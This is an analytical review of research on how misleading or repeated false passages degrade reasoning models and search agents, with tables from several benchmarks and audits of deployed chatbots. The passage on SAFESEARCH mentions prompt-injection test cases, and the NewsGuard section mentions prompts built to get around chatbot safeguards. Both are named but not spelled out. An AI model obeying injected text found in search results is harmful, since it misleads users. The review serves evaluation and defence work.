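Entropy is zero when the model is sure of the next token and rises as the probabilities of the possible tokens even out. A choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.47 bits when their probabilities are 90% and 10%, and 1 bit when both are 50%. Entropy rose steadily as the number of distractors grew, so a system could use it to decide when to abstain or search again. But the final score used the ten tokens with the highest entropy in each answer, and a longer answer has more chances to contain such tokens, so part of the rise may come from length.

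The agents with tools scored lower than the plain reasoning models with every kind of distractor, even random documents. Lee and colleagues suggest that the agents rely too much on tool output, carry guesses based on distractors into later planning steps, and respond to noisy prompts by calling the retriever again and collecting more irrelevant text. The last two explanations fit the idea that reasoning builds on early errors, but the comparison doesn't isolate either cause.

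Wang and colleagues tested Qwen3 with thinking switched off and found that the largest model was the most easily misled by false passages. Lee and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen3, presumably with thinking on, since they studied only reasoning models. They found that robustness generally rose with size, though the 14B and 32B models were nearly equally robust. The two studies also used different distractors, so thinking mode may not explain the different trend.

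### Long reasoning as a symptom

Confusion may lead a model both to write more and to answer wrongly. So even if the longest of five answers is usually the worst, the extra reasoning may not have caused the error.

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. On 70% of its attempts at a question, a model dismisses the distractors at once, writes a short answer and is right 95% of the time. On the other 30% it gets caught up in them, writes a long answer and is right 40% of the time. Length has no effect of its own here. If a researcher sorts five attempts by length, the shortest is almost always one of the unconfused ones, so it is right about 95% of the time. The longest is unconfused only when all five are, which has a probability of 0.7⁵, or 17%. Its accuracy is therefore:

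0.17 × 95% + 0.83 × 40% ≈ 49%

Accuracy appears to fall by 46 points as reasoning gets longer, but cutting the confused attempts short would not make them correct. A developer could still improve accuracy by generating several answers and keeping the one with the shortest reasoning, because this only requires that longer reasoning is wrong more often.

DeepSeek R1's results look like this example. Its accuracy fell from 70% to 30% when Gema and colleagues sorted its answers by length, but did not fall in the same way when they asked it to reason for longer. Claude Opus 4 got worse in both setups, so the instruction to think harder probably did cause some of its errors. Even the controlled setup is an imperfect test of length, because the models only loosely followed the requested amount of reasoning, and an instruction such as "ultrathink" may suggest the question is harder than it looks.

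Lee and colleagues provide evidence that confusion comes before the longer reasoning. They grouped distractors by how similar their embeddings were to the question's. As similarity rose, the models wrote more and got fewer questions right, but longer distractors did not lead to longer outputs. The models apparently used their extra reasoning on text that looked relevant. They may have used some of it to check and reject distractors, so the extra length could include corrections as well as errors.

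A distractor can mislead a model without making it reason for longer. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (Bae, Ok and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that reason about pictures. Visual distractors, such as objects added to photographs or extra diagrams placed around the figure in a maths problem, lowered accuracy at every length of reasoning, but the models reasoned for about as long as before. Irrelevant sentences in the question also lowered accuracy, but they made the reasoning longer.

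For visual distractors, the features mentioned in the reasoning mattered more than its length. Bae and colleagues measured what share of the visual features a model mentioned belonged to distractors. On photographs with conflicting objects, one model's accuracy was above 97% when that share was below 20%, and close to zero when it was above 50%. This correlation could also arise if the model had already reached a wrong answer and written its reasoning to match, so they blocked the final answer from drawing on particular parts of the reasoning. Accuracy rose when they blocked mentions of the distractors' features and fell when they blocked mentions of the target object's.

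That experiment is the most direct evidence that a distractor in the reasoning text affects the answer, though pictures and retrieved passages may not work alike. It also suggests keeping distractors out of the reasoning, without necessarily shortening it. Bae and colleagues tried this by telling the models to identify the main object first and reason only from its features. The gain was small on their photographs (0.5 to 1.2 points) and larger on an older set of bird pictures with misleading backgrounds (1.8 to 4.0 points).

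### Real search results that conflict

The tests discussed so far used distractors that researchers added to a prompt, while Pham and colleagues used Google search results. One of their questions asks for the most recent award that Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio won together for their work on neural networks. Most search results discuss the 2018 Turing Award, but the answer is the 2025 Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering. The pages about the Turing Award are ordinary out-of-scope passages.

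The full set has 254 questions. A core of 111, called Seal-0, contains those that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and several other models without built-in reasoning failed on 10 to 15 attempts. Low scores on Seal-0 are therefore partly a result of how the team chose the questions. The team ran OpenAI's reasoning models on it at three levels of effort:

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
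| o3-mini | 1.8% | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| o4-mini | 6.3% | 5.4% | 4.5% |
| o3 | 11.7% | 17.1% | 14.4% |

The figures are too noisy to support Pham and colleagues' conjecture that longer reasoning amplifies misleading information from the search results. Each question is worth 0.9 points, so o4-mini's steady decline amounts to two questions, and o3's drop from medium to high effort amounts to three. The table shows that more reasoning effort did not reliably improve scores, and the GPT-5 models behaved similarly.

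Using the computation for separate attempts produced more right answers than using it for longer reasoning. At medium effort, at least one of five attempts was right on 9% of the questions for o3-mini and 16.2% for o4-mini, about three times their scores for a single attempt. The models could therefore reach some right answers that they usually missed on a given try. A system would need a way to recognise the right attempt to benefit from this, and a majority vote would usually fail if most attempts followed the same misleading pages.

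In some of the sample reasoning, a model appears to find the answer and then abandon it. When asked how many times an American team had won the ICPC World Finals, a programming contest, since 1997, o3 wrote in its reasoning that MIT had won in 2022 and that this was probably the only win, but it then answered zero.

Distractors account for only part of the difficulty. Given only the documents with the evidence, o3-mini answered 56.7% of the 254 questions correctly and GPT-4.1 answered 48.0%. On a sample of 50 questions, five human researchers averaged 38.8% with unlimited searching. When they then received five pages per question, one with the right answer and four misleading or conflicting ones, they averaged 50.4%. They were right on 53.0% of the answers they gave within five minutes, which implies a much lower rate for the slower ones. Hard questions take longer, so this difference is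 not evidence that thinking longer makes people wrong.

Search results helped some reasoning models and hurt others. On the full set, DeepSeek R1 answered 22.4% of the questions correctly from memory but only 11.0% with search results in its prompt. Qwen3-235B rose from 4.3% to 11.4%, and a 14-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs rose from 0.9% to 10.6%. The three models' scores started far apart but ended within a point of each other, as if the models had all stopped using their own knowledge and answered from the same pages. A revised version of R1 from May 2025 lost less accuracy, falling from 19.3% to 15.4%.

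With ChatGPT's built-in search and high reasoning effort, GPT-5 improved from 37.8% to 63.8% on the full set, and from 38.9% to 64.6% on the questions whose search results conflict. GPT-5 could write its own queries and keep searching, whereas R1 had to work with the results in its prompt, so GPT-5's gain comes from searching and reasoning together. Pham and colleagues tested GPT-5 after releasing the questions, and they warn that it may have seen them in training or found them online.

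Scores on Seal-0 have risen since then, but the questions are still not easy. In May 2026, Wizwand's *Complex information-seeking on Seal-0*, a leaderboard that collects published results, listed Claude Opus 4.6 at 50% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 42.5%. Argus-35B-A3B, a system that runs several search agents in parallel, led with 56.2%. In August, AnotherWrapper's *Seal 0* (2026), which ranked only six models, put Kimi K2.5, an open model, first at 57.4%. Small differences between scores mean little, since the search tools and settings vary. For example, Wizwand's *Agent Capability Evaluation on SEAL 0* gives 51.4% for GPT-5 at high effort, while Pham and colleagues measured 43.2%. These are also single scores, so they don't show how much the reasoning contributed.

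### Some reasoning compared with none

Lee and colleagues tested only models with reasoning, so their results can't show whether a system would do better without it. The most relevant evidence on that still comes from Cao and colleagues, who found that switching reasoning off or cutting it to a minimum reduced robustness.

The puzzles by Gema and colleagues suggest the opposite, since models were nearly perfect on the numerical version without any reasoning, but those puzzles contain nothing to work out. A model that finds two different wages has to compare dates, and may also have to notice that one page is a personal blog and the other an official notice. A quick answer is more likely to be wrong there, so reasoning has more room to help. The simple calculation predicts gains in such cases and losses on easy questions, even if the model reasons the same way in both.

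It also predicts that any gain levels off. On Seal-0, o3 answered six more questions correctly at medium effort than at low effort, and raising the effort further did not help. But o3 may instead have improved at medium effort because it searched more and found better pages, since the effort setting can change an agent's searches as well as its reasoning. Separating the two explanations would require giving the model the same pages at every effort level.

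The type of distractor probably also matters. Longer reasoning gives a model more chance to check the date or place in an out-of-scope passage, but it adds no new evidence against a false passage. None of the experiments that varied reasoning length separated these two kinds of passage, and all used models from 2025.

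## Whether agents that search for themselves check what they find

A search agent can look for evidence against a false passage, while a reader model has only the passages in its prompt, however long it reasons. For example, an agent that finds $10.00 listed as California's 2015 minimum wage can search for the official schedule. *Information-Seeking Agents in the Wild* (Dammu, 2026) describes agents as taking over work that search engines left to the user, including inspecting sources and revising assumptions.

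Once an agent accepts a wrong figure, such as $10.00, it may base later queries on it or stop searching. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) reports that systems that write long research reports often store interim findings and draw on them when they write. An early mistake can therefore last until the final text.

Accuracy after an agent has met a false page therefore depends on two abilities, finding good evidence and weighing it. The formula for retrievers applies to agents too:

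A1 = r·G + (1 − r)·N

Here r is the share of questions on which the agent finds good evidence, and G and N are its accuracy with and without that evidence. As an invented example, if r is 80%, G is 90% and N is 10%, overall accuracy is 74%. If the false page misdirects later queries and r drops to 30%, accuracy falls to 34%, even though the agent weighs evidence as well as before. The agents tested by Lee and colleagues did worse than plain reasoning models when distractors were present, but that comparison doesn't show which ability failed.

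### One false article in an invented web

Shah and Ozgur designed their test so that models couldn't answer from memory. They had GPT-5 write four fictional worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, 43% of which had low credibility. The laws, companies and studies in these worlds don't exist, so no model can have learned about them. They also removed every question that GPT-5 answered correctly without searching in at least two of four attempts, leaving 587 questions.

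An agent could search and read for up to 100 rounds. Each search returned the titles, snippets and domains of ten articles, and the agent chose which to read in full. In the adversarial condition, Shah and Ozgur put one false article at the top of the first list of results and left the rest of the collection unchanged. Every agent attempted every question ten times in each condition.

One question is about the maximum penalty for deploying an unlicensed autonomous agent in financial markets. At least four articles give the correct figure, $2.5 million. The false article gives $8.7 million and calls the usual figure a misunderstanding. In a typical failure, GPT-4o searched once, read only the false article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. GPT-5 sometimes read five or six articles, including true ones, but weighed the evidence wrongly and still answered $8.7 million.

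| Agent | Accuracy without the false article | Accuracy with it | Points lost | Share of accuracy retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% | 46.9 | 28% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% | 31.7 | 35% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% | 30.7 | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% | 23.4 | 14% |

Two smaller models, o4-mini and o1-mini, scored below 1% in both conditions, so their results reveal nothing about distractors.

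This table gives some support to all three views. Models with higher clean accuracy were also more accurate with the false article, as the protection view predicts, but they lost more points, which fits the exposure view. In support of the separation view, o3 kept a larger share of its accuracy than GPT-5, whose lead over o3 shrank from 16.7 points to 1.5 with the false article.

GPT-5 is the most reliable of the four if they all encounter such an article equally often, but encountering one more often can cancel out the gain from a better model. GPT-5 facing one on 36% of questions (16.7 / 46.9) would be as reliable as o3 facing none.

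The agents hardly reacted to the conflict. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 tool calls per question without the false article and 6.61 with it. An agent that had detected the contradiction should have searched noticeably more. Extra searching didn't always help. On one question about the order of regulatory events, GPT-5 made 162 tool calls and still got the order wrong. On another, o1 made ten calls and answered that the data were incomplete, although several articles contained the necessary information.

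Stated confidence stayed high as accuracy fell sharply. If an agent's accuracy falls by 46.9 points while its confidence stays the same, a user who looks at the confidence figure gets no warning. Two standard measures of calibration error worsened for all four models in the table.

People did far better with the same search tool, scoring 98% without the false article and 93% with it. Shah and Ozgur present this result only to show that the questions were solvable. The sample was 50 questions from one world, and the same questions appeared in both conditions, so some people may have remembered an answer. There must have been more answers than questions, because 93% of 50 is not a whole number. The participants knew that the world was fictional and that some articles might be false. The agents were also told in their prompt to be sceptical, expect fabrications and compare sources where possible.

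Even so, every model got the same plain prompt. The test doesn't show how well an agent would do if it had to find two independent sources before answering, as a product might require. All six models came from OpenAI. GPT-5 also wrote the articles, so its own results could reflect some affinity with text in its own style. The accuracy figures count answers taken from the false article together with other mistakes.

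Shah and Ozgur tested a false article only as the first search result, and they describe their estimate of vulnerability as a lower bound. For a single false article, their estimate is more likely to be close to the worst case, because agents are most likely to open the first result. Shah and Ozgur suspect that agents treat a high rank as a sign of reliability, but they didn't vary the rank to test this. Zhu, Li and colleagues (*Is Deep Research Reliable*, 2026) found that rank had limited influence on whether deep-research agents, which write long reports from many sources, adopted a false conclusion. The source's apparent authority and the agent's design mattered more.

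### Older and newer models on the same test

Zhan and colleagues ran some of the same tests on two generations of models. They used a program to intercept and alter what the agent's tools returned, starting with more than 11,000 tasks on five models from 2024.

In one set of tasks, agents judged claims that professional fact-checkers had already assessed. Zero, one, three or five of every ten passages they retrieved were false. The drift rate, which is the share of verdicts that were wrong, excluding abstentions, averaged 7.9% with no false passages, 40.2% with one, 55.8% with three and 57.9% with five. The first false passage therefore accounted for most of the increase.

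The other tasks tested navigation. Agents followed references through a network of real scientific papers, to which the researchers had added fake papers that cited each other in a loop. The entry rate is the share of runs in which an agent reached a fake paper. An agent can reach one without believing anything false, but it uses up some of its ten tool calls by doing so.

Zhan and colleagues then ran about 100 tasks of each kind on five newer models. Four of these have a predecessor in the first group:

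| Models, older → newer | Drift rate with five false passages | Entry rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5.2 | 58.0% → 39.1% | 94.6% → 51.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet → Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% → 26.3% | 25.3% → 58.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-V3.2 | 66.2% → 52.4% | 74.7% → 71.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B → Qwen3.5-397B | 76.2% → 46.5% | 96.1% → 99.0% |

The drift rate fell in all four families. This is good evidence for the protection view, because the protocol stayed the same while the models improved. The newer figures each have a margin of error of about 10 points, so the fall for Claude alone could be chance, but a fall in all four families probably isn't. The newer models still got 26% to 52% of their verdicts wrong. They also had no outside source to consult, so the test measures how well agents weigh conflicting passages, not whether they look for more.

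Entry rates changed less consistently. Claude's more than doubled, possibly because the newer model uses its tools more. The older Claude both retrieved a paper and followed a reference in only 110 of 447 runs, and in those runs its entry rate was 50.9%, close to the newer model's 58.0%. An agent that does more on its own has more chances to enter fake papers, as the exposure view predicts. But the newer GPT and Claude models also left the fake papers faster. In loops of the same length, they spent about 19% of their steps among them, compared with 43% for GPT-4o and 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

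Zhan and colleagues' comparison of models doesn't support their conclusion that resistance to one kind of deception often comes with greater vulnerability to the other. In the older group, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest drift rate and the lowest entry rate, apart from a Llama model that hardly used its tools, and Qwen2.5 had the highest of both. In the newer group, the two models with the lowest drift rates also had the lowest entry rates.

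There is better evidence for the weaker claim that progress against one kind of deception doesn't guarantee progress against the other. Qwen's drift rate fell by 30 points between generations, but it still entered nearly every trap. Zhan and colleagues also trained a statistical model to predict from features of a run whether one kind of deception would succeed. It did little better than chance when predicting the other kind.

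The agents sometimes judged claims by their tone. When the researchers rewrote true claims in cautious language such as "results suggest", the agents rejected 14.5% of them, compared with 6.8% when the language was confident. The percentages imply only about 15 claims per model, so the difference is roughly five errors.

Few studies have tested the several successors to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on false evidence. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text* (2026) tested whether Claude Opus 5 adopts false claims returned by a tool, but the task gave the model no independent source to check them against.

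### Whether a better design makes an agent more careful

An agent's behaviour also depends on the program around the model, which decides how many searches it can make and whether it reviews the results. Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAFESEARCH*, compared three such designs with 17 models in September 2025:

- A fixed workflow searches once for the user's exact words and passes the results to the model.
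- A tool-calling agent decides for itself when to search, up to three times.
- A deep-research agent splits the question into several queries, reviews what it has found and searches again, for up to three rounds.

Each test case mixed one unreliable page into real search results, and only in the first search, so that the agent could correct itself later. The 300 cases comprised 60 each for misinformation, bias, advertising, harmful content and prompt injection. A separate model judged whether the final answer showed the harm that the case was meant to provoke, and people agreed with its judgements more than 95% of the time.

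GPT-4.1-mini had the highest failure rate, 90.5%, in the fixed workflow. Reasoning models and the deep-research design generally resisted better, and agents built on GPT-5 could be both safe and helpful. These results support the protection view and look more encouraging than those from the invented worlds, where letting agents keep searching helped little.

Part of deep research's advantage may come from dilution, which could make an agent safer even if it checks nothing. If each search returns ten pages, one unreliable page is a tenth of what the fixed workflow retrieves with one search, but only a sixtieth of what an agent retrieves with six.

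The failure rates are higher than a typical user would experience, because Dong and colleagues kept only cases in which the unreliable page had already caused the intended harm in a baseline agent, and set them after the models' training ended, so memory was little help. A fifth of the cases also tested prompt injection, not distractors. The comparisons between designs and models are more informative than the rates. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents*, likewise found that patterns of vulnerability differed between the 13 models they tested on manipulated web content.

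Reminding the agents that search results can be unreliable offered only limited protection. Dong and colleagues attribute this to a gap between what models know and what they do. Wang and colleagues saw a similar gap in models that could recognise an out-of-scope passage when asked but sometimes used it anyway. The sceptical prompt in the invented worlds also didn't prevent the collapse.

As a rough measure of exposure on the real web, Dong and colleagues also found that 380 of 8,933 highly ranked results for ordinary queries (4.3%) came from content farms or similar sites. If such results were spread evenly, a list of ten would contain at least one in about 36% of searches (1 − 0.957¹⁰). They probably cluster on certain topics, which would lower that share, and many low-quality pages don't suggest a wrong answer to the question being asked. The researchers also put 1,000 health questions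 to Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with and without search. Search changed its yes-or-no answer in 46 cases, often towards accepting a risky or unproven treatment.

### When the evidence is bad throughout

A careful agent should sometimes conclude that it can't answer. Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026), in *DeepStress*, created such situations by replacing the search engine with a language model that wrote one document for each query. They controlled whether the document was relevant, whether it was true and whether its source looked trustworthy. They tested six versions of OpenAI's small GPT-5 models and six open agents with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The questions came from BrowseComp-Plus and HotpotQA, a set that requires combining facts from Wikipedia.

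The agents were worse at rejecting false documents than irrelevant ones. SpiqaDR, a small agent for scientific literature, abstained on 38.0% of questions when every document was irrelevant but on only 15.2% when every document was false. For DR-Tulu, an open research agent, the share of wrong answers was 33.8% with irrelevant documents and 59.1% with false ones.

Some agents ignored obvious warning signs. Search-R1, an open agent trained by rewarding correct final answers, answered 78% to 80% of questions correctly however dubious the sources looked, and it didn't abstain more often when they looked worse. The dubious-looking documents were still true, so ignoring their appearance didn't reduce its accuracy, but it might on the open web.

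To give credit for caution, Rousseau and colleagues propose a reliability-aware score. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong or malformed answer earns 0. An agent that abstains or runs out of searches earns 1 − ρ, where ρ is the product of the shares of documents that were trustworthy, relevant and true. If every document lacks one of these properties, ρ is 0 and abstaining earns as much as a correct answer. The amount by which the score falls short of 1 is then the share of wrong or malformed answers, which makes it possible to work out the last two columns here:

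| System | Correct with reliable documents | Correct with bad documents | Abstained or ran out of searches | Wrong or malformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 71% | 41% | 49% | 10% |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 81% | 43% | 45% | 12% |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 63% | 27% | 69% | 4% |
| Search-R1 | 80% | 35% | 2% | 63% |

The columns for bad documents show averages over three conditions, each using documents that all lacked one property. GPT-5-mini at medium effort and Search-R1 were almost equally accurate with reliable documents, but Search-R1 gave about five times as many wrong or malformed answers with bad ones. Consistent with the separation view, systems with similar accuracy on reliable documents can behave very differently when the evidence is bad. Rousseau and colleagues attribute the difference to training, because rewarding only correct answers gives an agent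 no incentive to abstain. This explanation is plausible but untested, since the two models differ in many other ways.

At high effort, GPT-5-mini often searched until it reached its limit of 100 calls. This happened on 32.0% of questions even when all the documents were reliable, and on 62.7% when all of them looked untrustworthy. It gave very few wrong answers but also fewer correct ones than at low effort, and with bad documents it cost about 18 times as much to run.

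Correct answers don't always show that an agent has checked anything. With only false documents available, GPT-5-mini at medium effort still answered 60% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, while scores on BrowseComp-Plus fell almost to zero. The systems showed the same pattern without a search tool, so they were probably answering the HotpotQA questions from memory. In the formula for agents, a high N can therefore be mistaken for a high G.

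The simulation has its own weaknesses. Each search returned a single document, so an agent never saw two sources disagree in one list. When people checked a sample, they reported errors in 13 of their 69 judgements of supposedly true documents, so even the reliable condition wasn't fully reliable. The false documents also weren't written to agree with each other. If half the documents are true, an agent can look for the figure that recurs, which is a sensible strategy unless the false documents repeat each other.

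### Many pages repeating one false claim

Agreement between pages is strong evidence only if the pages are independent. Suppose, in an invented case, that each page on a subject has a 70% chance of being right and that all wrong pages give the same figure. If a figure starts with even odds of being right, one page that gives it raises the odds to 7 to 3, or about 2.3 to 1. Eight independent pages that agree raise the odds to (7/3)⁸, or nearly 900 to 1, but eight copies of one page leave them at 2.3 to 1.

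An agent usually can't tell whether the documents it finds are independent. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) points out that even documents that look independent may rest on a common source that nobody recorded. This also happens outside the laboratory. *GEOHunter* (2026) traced a promotional claim that appeared on several related web pages and in the answers of AI assistants.

Yang, Zeng and Li (2026), in *EchoSpec*, tested how repeating a false claim affects agents' answers to 1,114 questions that require several facts from Wikipedia. They added up to eight reworded copies of the claim to a collection of 21 million passages and left the passage with the correct answer in place. With one copy added, four open agents of 7 to 32 billion parameters gave the planted answer to 29% to 48% of the questions that each had answered correctly without the copies. With eight copies, they did so for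 58% to 66%.

Model size made almost no difference. Eight copies of the same claim misled Qwen2.5-7B on 61% of questions and Qwen2.5-32B on 63%. Search-R1, which is the 7B model trained to search, was misled on 66%, so that training made it slightly more vulnerable to repeated claims.

Search-R1 also searched less when the collection held copies of a claim. It averaged 2.49 searches per question in the original collection and about 1.9 with eight copies, whether the claim was true or false, apparently because it stopped as soon as it found a passage with an answer. Eight copies of the true claim raised the four agents' accuracy from 17–26% to 48–57%, while eight copies of the false one lowered it to 5–9%.

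The data make it possible to separate finding from weighing. These are the figures for Qwen2.5-7B, with the last row calculated from the others:

| | One copy | Eight copies |
|---|---|---|
| Found the passage with the correct answer | 52.6% | 20.1% |
| Misled after finding it | 39.2% | 30.8% |
| Misled without finding it | 52.2% | 69.7% |
| Misled overall | 45% | 62% |

If the agent had still found the correct passage 52.6% of the time with eight copies, it would have been misled on about 49% of questions instead of 62%. Roughly three quarters of the increase therefore comes from finding the correct passage less often. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, allowing more searches or forcing the agent to continue wasn't enough to solve the problem. The agent needs different queries. To find out where a film's director was born, for example, it has to search for the director by name rather than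 for the answer the copies suggest.

Yang and colleagues conclude that agents weigh evidence well once they have it. That is too favorable, since Qwen2.5-7B was misled about three times in ten even when it had the correct passage. The questions may also have been easier in the runs where agents found the passage despite eight copies, so supplying it in the other runs might help less than the table suggests. And the agents saw at most twelve passages per question, three from each of four searches, so once the copies appeared, there was little room for other passages.

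This limit may explain why Zhu and colleagues found that misleading documents after the first had little added influence on deep-research agents. An agent that reads dozens of pages is more likely to reach the correct one, however many misleading copies there are. The drift rates that Zhan and colleagues reported fall in between, rising sharply from one false passage to three but hardly at all from three to five.

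Newer open models may be better at this. EchoNet, a developer's benchmark of nine open models, seems to be known only from a second-hand summary, Daily News' *EchoNet Benchmark Tests 9 Open LLMs on Spotting Misinformation in Agentic Search*. According to the summary, the models easily spotted isolated false pages, but average accuracy fell by 22 points when several false pages agreed with each other and contradicted one real source. Two recent models, GLM 5.2 and Qwen3.8, were never misled. If accurate, this is a large improvement over the Qwen2.5 models, which even a single copy often misled. But the summary doesn't give the number of questions or their difficulty, and the two tests are too different for a direct comparison.

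Detecting copies would solve only part of the problem. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) tested rules for deciding which claims a group of agents should store for later use. A rule that required support from an independent source never admitted word-for-word copies, but it admitted a false claim in 72% of cases when the second source reworded the first. Given perfect information about which texts were copies, the rule rejected every false claim supported only by a reworded copy, but it still admitted 95% of those supported by a separately written source.

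## What audits of deployed assistants have found

The agents in these experiments read pages that researchers had written, planted or collected in advance. An auditor instead questions a live product, which searches the real web using the company's own ranking and filters and whichever model the company offers at the time. Any false pages it finds are there because someone made a mistake, wanted to influence the public or had something to sell, and the search ranks them against whatever true pages exist.

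An outside auditor can't remove a false page from an assistant's search results and ask again, and often can't tell whether a wrong answer came from a page or from the model's memory. Comparisons over time are also weak, because different false claims circulate each month and companies update their products without notice, sometimes in response to the audit itself.

Auditors also tend to ask about claims they know to be false, so their results are closer to accuracy under distractors than to overall reliability. The match is approximate because an assistant may answer such a question without having read a misleading page.

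### False stories spread by governments

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* describes an audit that the American radio network ran in July 2026 with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims. They chose 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them, all of which first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. For each story they wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true. For example, one question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. They put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude) and to four search engines.

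An answer counted as a debunk only if it opened by correcting the story, analysed the claim or its sources accurately and reached the right conclusion. It was a complete failure if it did none of these and muddled if it did only some. The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. The AI summaries that Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo place above their search results did so more than half the time overall, but less often than the chatbots. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories they covered, Bing's failed to debunk most of theirs, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. These rates cover different sets of questions, because Google produced a summary for 27 of the 30 questions and Bing for fewer than half.

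Ordinary search results have no matching figure, since a list of links doesn't debunk anything. NPR instead counted a search as a failure if every relevant link on the first page repeated the story uncritically, and compared the failure rate with how often the AI tools didn't challenge the story at all. The chatbots did best on this measure, followed by the search engines and then the summaries. The test is lenient on search engines, because a single sound link at the bottom of the page is enough to pass, whether or not anyone opens it.

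Counting only complete failures is also generous to chatbots. One Meta AI answer to the researchers included the false claim that a French magazine had reported thousands of Ukrainian soldiers staying in France illegally after medical treatment. Pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread a video made to look like the magazine's work. The sixth paragraph of the answer included a caveat that Meta AI couldn't find official confirmation. NPR didn't accept such answers as debunks, but a late caveat is enough to keep an answer from counting as a complete failure.

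Still, these were the products people were using in July 2026, and they did better than most laboratory results would suggest. Some examined their sources. When the researchers asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT warned that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sources more often than its successful ones, which suggests a remaining weakness. The sources may have misled it, or it may have had little else to cite on those stories.

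The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports a larger audit from May 2026, in which the startup Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions. The chatbots cited state-controlled media in 35% of their answers on foreign policy, and ChatGPT did so in 51%. Counting citations alone would exaggerate the problem, because an assistant may cite a source to warn against it, as ChatGPT did with the petition. Forum AI also found factual errors in nearly 36% of answers about elections, although it used its own AI model to grade them.

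Google objected that NPR's questions were "rare" and unlike normal use. The objection has some force, because rarity limits how often users see bad answers. If such questions made up 1% of the total (an invented figure), failures on a quarter of them would affect only one question in 400. Google also said it had updated some of the answers, and Bing no longer produces AI summaries for the failed questions that NPR shared with Microsoft. Repeating the audit with the same questions would therefore overstate any improvement.

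### Whether false answers doubled in a year

NewsGuard has run its own audits since 2024. It usually tests ten or eleven chatbots on ten false claims from the news, using three prompts for each claim. One prompt is neutral, one assumes the claim is true, and one tries to get around the chatbot's safeguards (TechBriefly, 2025). The average result therefore includes attacks that an ordinary user wouldn't make.

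The best-known result comes from NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), which found that chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of answers in August 2024 and in 35% a year later. Over the same period, the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) attributes this to companies giving chatbots access to the web and letting them respond to more prompts during that year.

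The August comparison looks different next to the audits from June and July 2025:

| NewsGuard audit | Repeated the false claim | Declined to answer | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28.5% | 11.5% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

Debunks rose by 14 points between the two Augusts, so the chatbots gave more correct answers as well as more false ones. The formula for overall reliability counts a refusal as an error and would record an improvement. For users, the verdict depends on how much harm a false answer does. Suppose a refusal is worth nothing and a false answer does c times as much harm as a correct answer does good. The chatbots of 2024 were then preferable if

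51 − 18c > 65 − 35c, which means c > 14/17 ≈ 0.82

On these figures, the older chatbots are therefore better if a false answer does at least as much harm as a correct one does good.

Much of the rise in false answers could be because the chatbots stopped refusing prompts. In August 2024, they answered 69% of the prompts and repeated the false claim on 18%, so 26% of their answers repeated it. If they had answered the remaining prompts at the same error rate, the overall rate would have been 26%, which accounts for 8 points of the 17-point rise. The refused prompts may have been harder than average, in which case the change explains more.

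Fewer refusals probably don't explain the whole increase in false claims. The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information* reports that Perplexity debunked every claim in August 2024 but repeated false claims in 46.67% of its answers a year later. Perplexity had no refusals in 2024, so a drop in refusals can't explain its change. New access to search can't explain it either, because Perplexity had searched the web since its launch. As one of ten chatbots, it raised the average by 4.7 points on its own, which leaves about 12 points that fewer refusals by the other chatbots could account for.

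The size of the rise is doubtful. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) put the rate of false answers at 20%, a month before the 35% result. If the one-year comparison had ended in July, it would have shown false answers barely rising while debunks rose from 51% to 75%. The set of chatbots was slightly different in July, but the choice of claims probably matters more, because each audit uses only ten. If the rate at which chatbots repeat a claim varied between claims with a standard deviation of 25 points (an invented but plausible figure), the average over ten claims would have a standard error of 25/√10, or about 8 points, however many chatbots were tested.

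The same caution applies to the August 2025 ranking of products, where the rate of false answers ranged from 10% for Claude to 56.67% for Inflection's Pi, with Gemini at 16.67% and ChatGPT at 40%. Each figure rests on 30 answers about ten claims. The gap between Claude and ChatGPT (3 false answers against 12) still suggests that products from leading companies can differ greatly in how they handle false claims, as the separation view would predict. The audit doesn't show whether the difference comes from the model, the search engine or the company's filters.

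The trend in 2025 was more favourable for ordinary news questions. Sims, in *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong*, reports that the share of answers with serious errors fell from 51% to 37% between two rounds of tests by the BBC, the second conducted with other public broadcasters. This is compatible with NewsGuard's findings, because a chatbot with web search can get better at reporting the news while getting worse at handling the falsehoods that circulate alongside it.

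### What counts as a failure

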